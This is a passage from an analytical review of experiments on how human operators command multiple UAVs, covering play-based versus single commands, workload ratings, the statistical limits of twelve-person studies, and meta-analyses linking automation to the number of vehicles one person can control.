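The play performs better than single commands when time counts, but worse when it doesn't. If every incorrect attack hits the wrong vehicle, as in the last row, single commands again perform better, with two such attacks against the play's four.

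Without the penalty for wrong attacks, the two methods tie when

$$180 - 1200p = 160 - 700p, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 0.04.$$

Using the play saves 500 seconds but misses two targets, which works out to 250 seconds per target. A commander who would accept a longer delay than that to save a target should choose single commands. Otherwise, the play is the better choice. An experiment can measure the missed targets and the time saved, but it can't determine how much each is worth.

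A model from Cummings's laboratory estimated how many combat UAVs one person can control. Unlike the 2018 composite score, it counted time, penalizing delays caused by inefficient human decisions as well as fuel use and missed targets. It predicted the best results with two to four aircraft and a significant decline beyond about five. Those numbers would probably change if the model penalized delays less or missed targets more.

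### Why workload ratings may not change

Operators can keep working just as hard when an interface saves them effort. Suppose an operator spends 40 seconds of each minute on the main task and the other 20 marking cars, at five seconds per car. If a play cuts the main task to 30 seconds, the operator can mark six cars a minute instead of four, but is still busy for the whole minute and has little reason to report a lower workload.

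Operators should rate their workload lower only if they run out of extra work. An operator with five cars a minute to mark, for example, would be busy for 55 seconds and rest for five. In the 2018 missions, a third of the civilian vehicles remained unmarked even when operators used plays, so they always had more to do. The secondary task in the 2009 experiment may have offered less extra work, which would help explain why ratings fell.

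RoboFlag offers some support for this account. Parasuraman and colleagues also modeled the job as a network of tasks and ran the model many times with random variation. The model closely reproduced the changes in workload between interfaces. This suggests that the amount and timing of the work explained much of the difference, although a good match doesn't prove that the model had the right causes.

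MAUVE needs no such explanation for its veto level, which improved neither the workload ratings nor the speed of replies to messages.

### What twelve people can rule out

Both MAUVE and the 2018 MUSIM experiment had twelve participants and found no significant difference in workload. That is weak evidence that workload was equal. If twelve people each try two interfaces and the differences between their two ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% confidence interval extends

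$$2.20 \times \frac{15}{\sqrt{12}} \approx 9.5$$

points on either side of the average difference. An observed difference of zero would therefore be compatible with a true difference of nine points in either direction. If the twelve people work in six pairs and the pair is the unit of analysis, the same spread gives an interval of about 16 points on either side.

MAUVE's results rule out even less because each level had only three people. If ratings vary between people with a standard deviation of 15, the interval for the difference between two levels extends about 28 points each way. The results are therefore compatible with a large reduction in workload, a large increase, or no large change.

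To show that two interfaces are practically equal, researchers first have to decide the largest difference they would ignore. With the same 15-point spread and each person using both interfaces, they would need nearly 80 people for an 80% chance of showing that the true difference is less than five points. None of the experiments in the table had half that many.

### Reviews of many studies

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues' meta-analysis supports a broad link between automation and the number of vehicles one person can control. The systems they compare range from one aircraft with little automation beyond an autopilot to 12 missiles that navigate by themselves. But three of the comparison's nine rows come from a single paper, and one concerns air traffic control. The researchers also assigned the levels of automation afterwards to experiments that weren't designed to answer their question.

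The link is also much clearer for navigation than for decisions about the mission. In four of the nine rows, the software suggested mission decisions and the operator approved them. The maximum number of vehicles in those rows was 2, 4, 4 and 12. The row with 12 involved the missiles, which fly fast in one direction and leave little time for human intervention. The difference between four and 12 may therefore come from the type of vehicle as much as from the automation, and requiring approval doesn't determine the number by itself.

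Even the figure of 12 depends on how a limit is defined. Chen and colleagues describe what appears to be the same missile experiment but give the limit as 16 before performance declined. One review may give the largest number that operators handled well, and the other the number at which problems began. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues note that most of the studies relied on experts to judge whether performance was acceptable, without a measurable standard that others could apply.

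The reviews give more reason for caution about returning to manual control than Shaw's result does. Chen and colleagues cite a study of automated fault diagnosis in which the highest level of automation improved routine work but left people worse at doing the job manually. The researchers recommended medium levels where manual skills matter. The people in that study had to take over a task that software had been doing for them, which is more like relying on plays for months than facing one surprise in a session.

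The most relevant later review is Hocraffer and Nam's 2017 meta-analysis of 27 papers on controlling swarms of UAVs. According to Huttner and Friedrich's summary in *Current Challenges in Mission Planning Systems for UAVs*, it favours more autonomy, interfaces adapted to the user and the mission, and less switching between aircraft and tasks. These recommendations agree with the explanations based on fit and with the 2009 result, where one play switched between aircraft for the operator. But they don't include an estimate of how much a larger command helps, and Hocraffer and Nam found few guidelines that hold across different uses of swarms. Ernst and colleagues still cited the meta-analysis in 2026 when they designed their fighter display.

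Huttner and Friedrich's review of work from 2017 to 2023 shows why newer evidence is scarce. They narrowed 478 search results to 25 papers, of which nine were experimental evaluations and eight were proofs of concept. Twelve dealt with combining ways of giving commands, such as speech, touch and gesture, while only three of the titles mention plays, objectives or task-based guidance. None of the 25 reports an experiment from the table above, although IMPACT, the second MUSIM experiment and the Munich experiment all appeared in those years. The review is therefore useful for learning about new kinds of interface, but not for confirming or refuting the patterns in these experiments.
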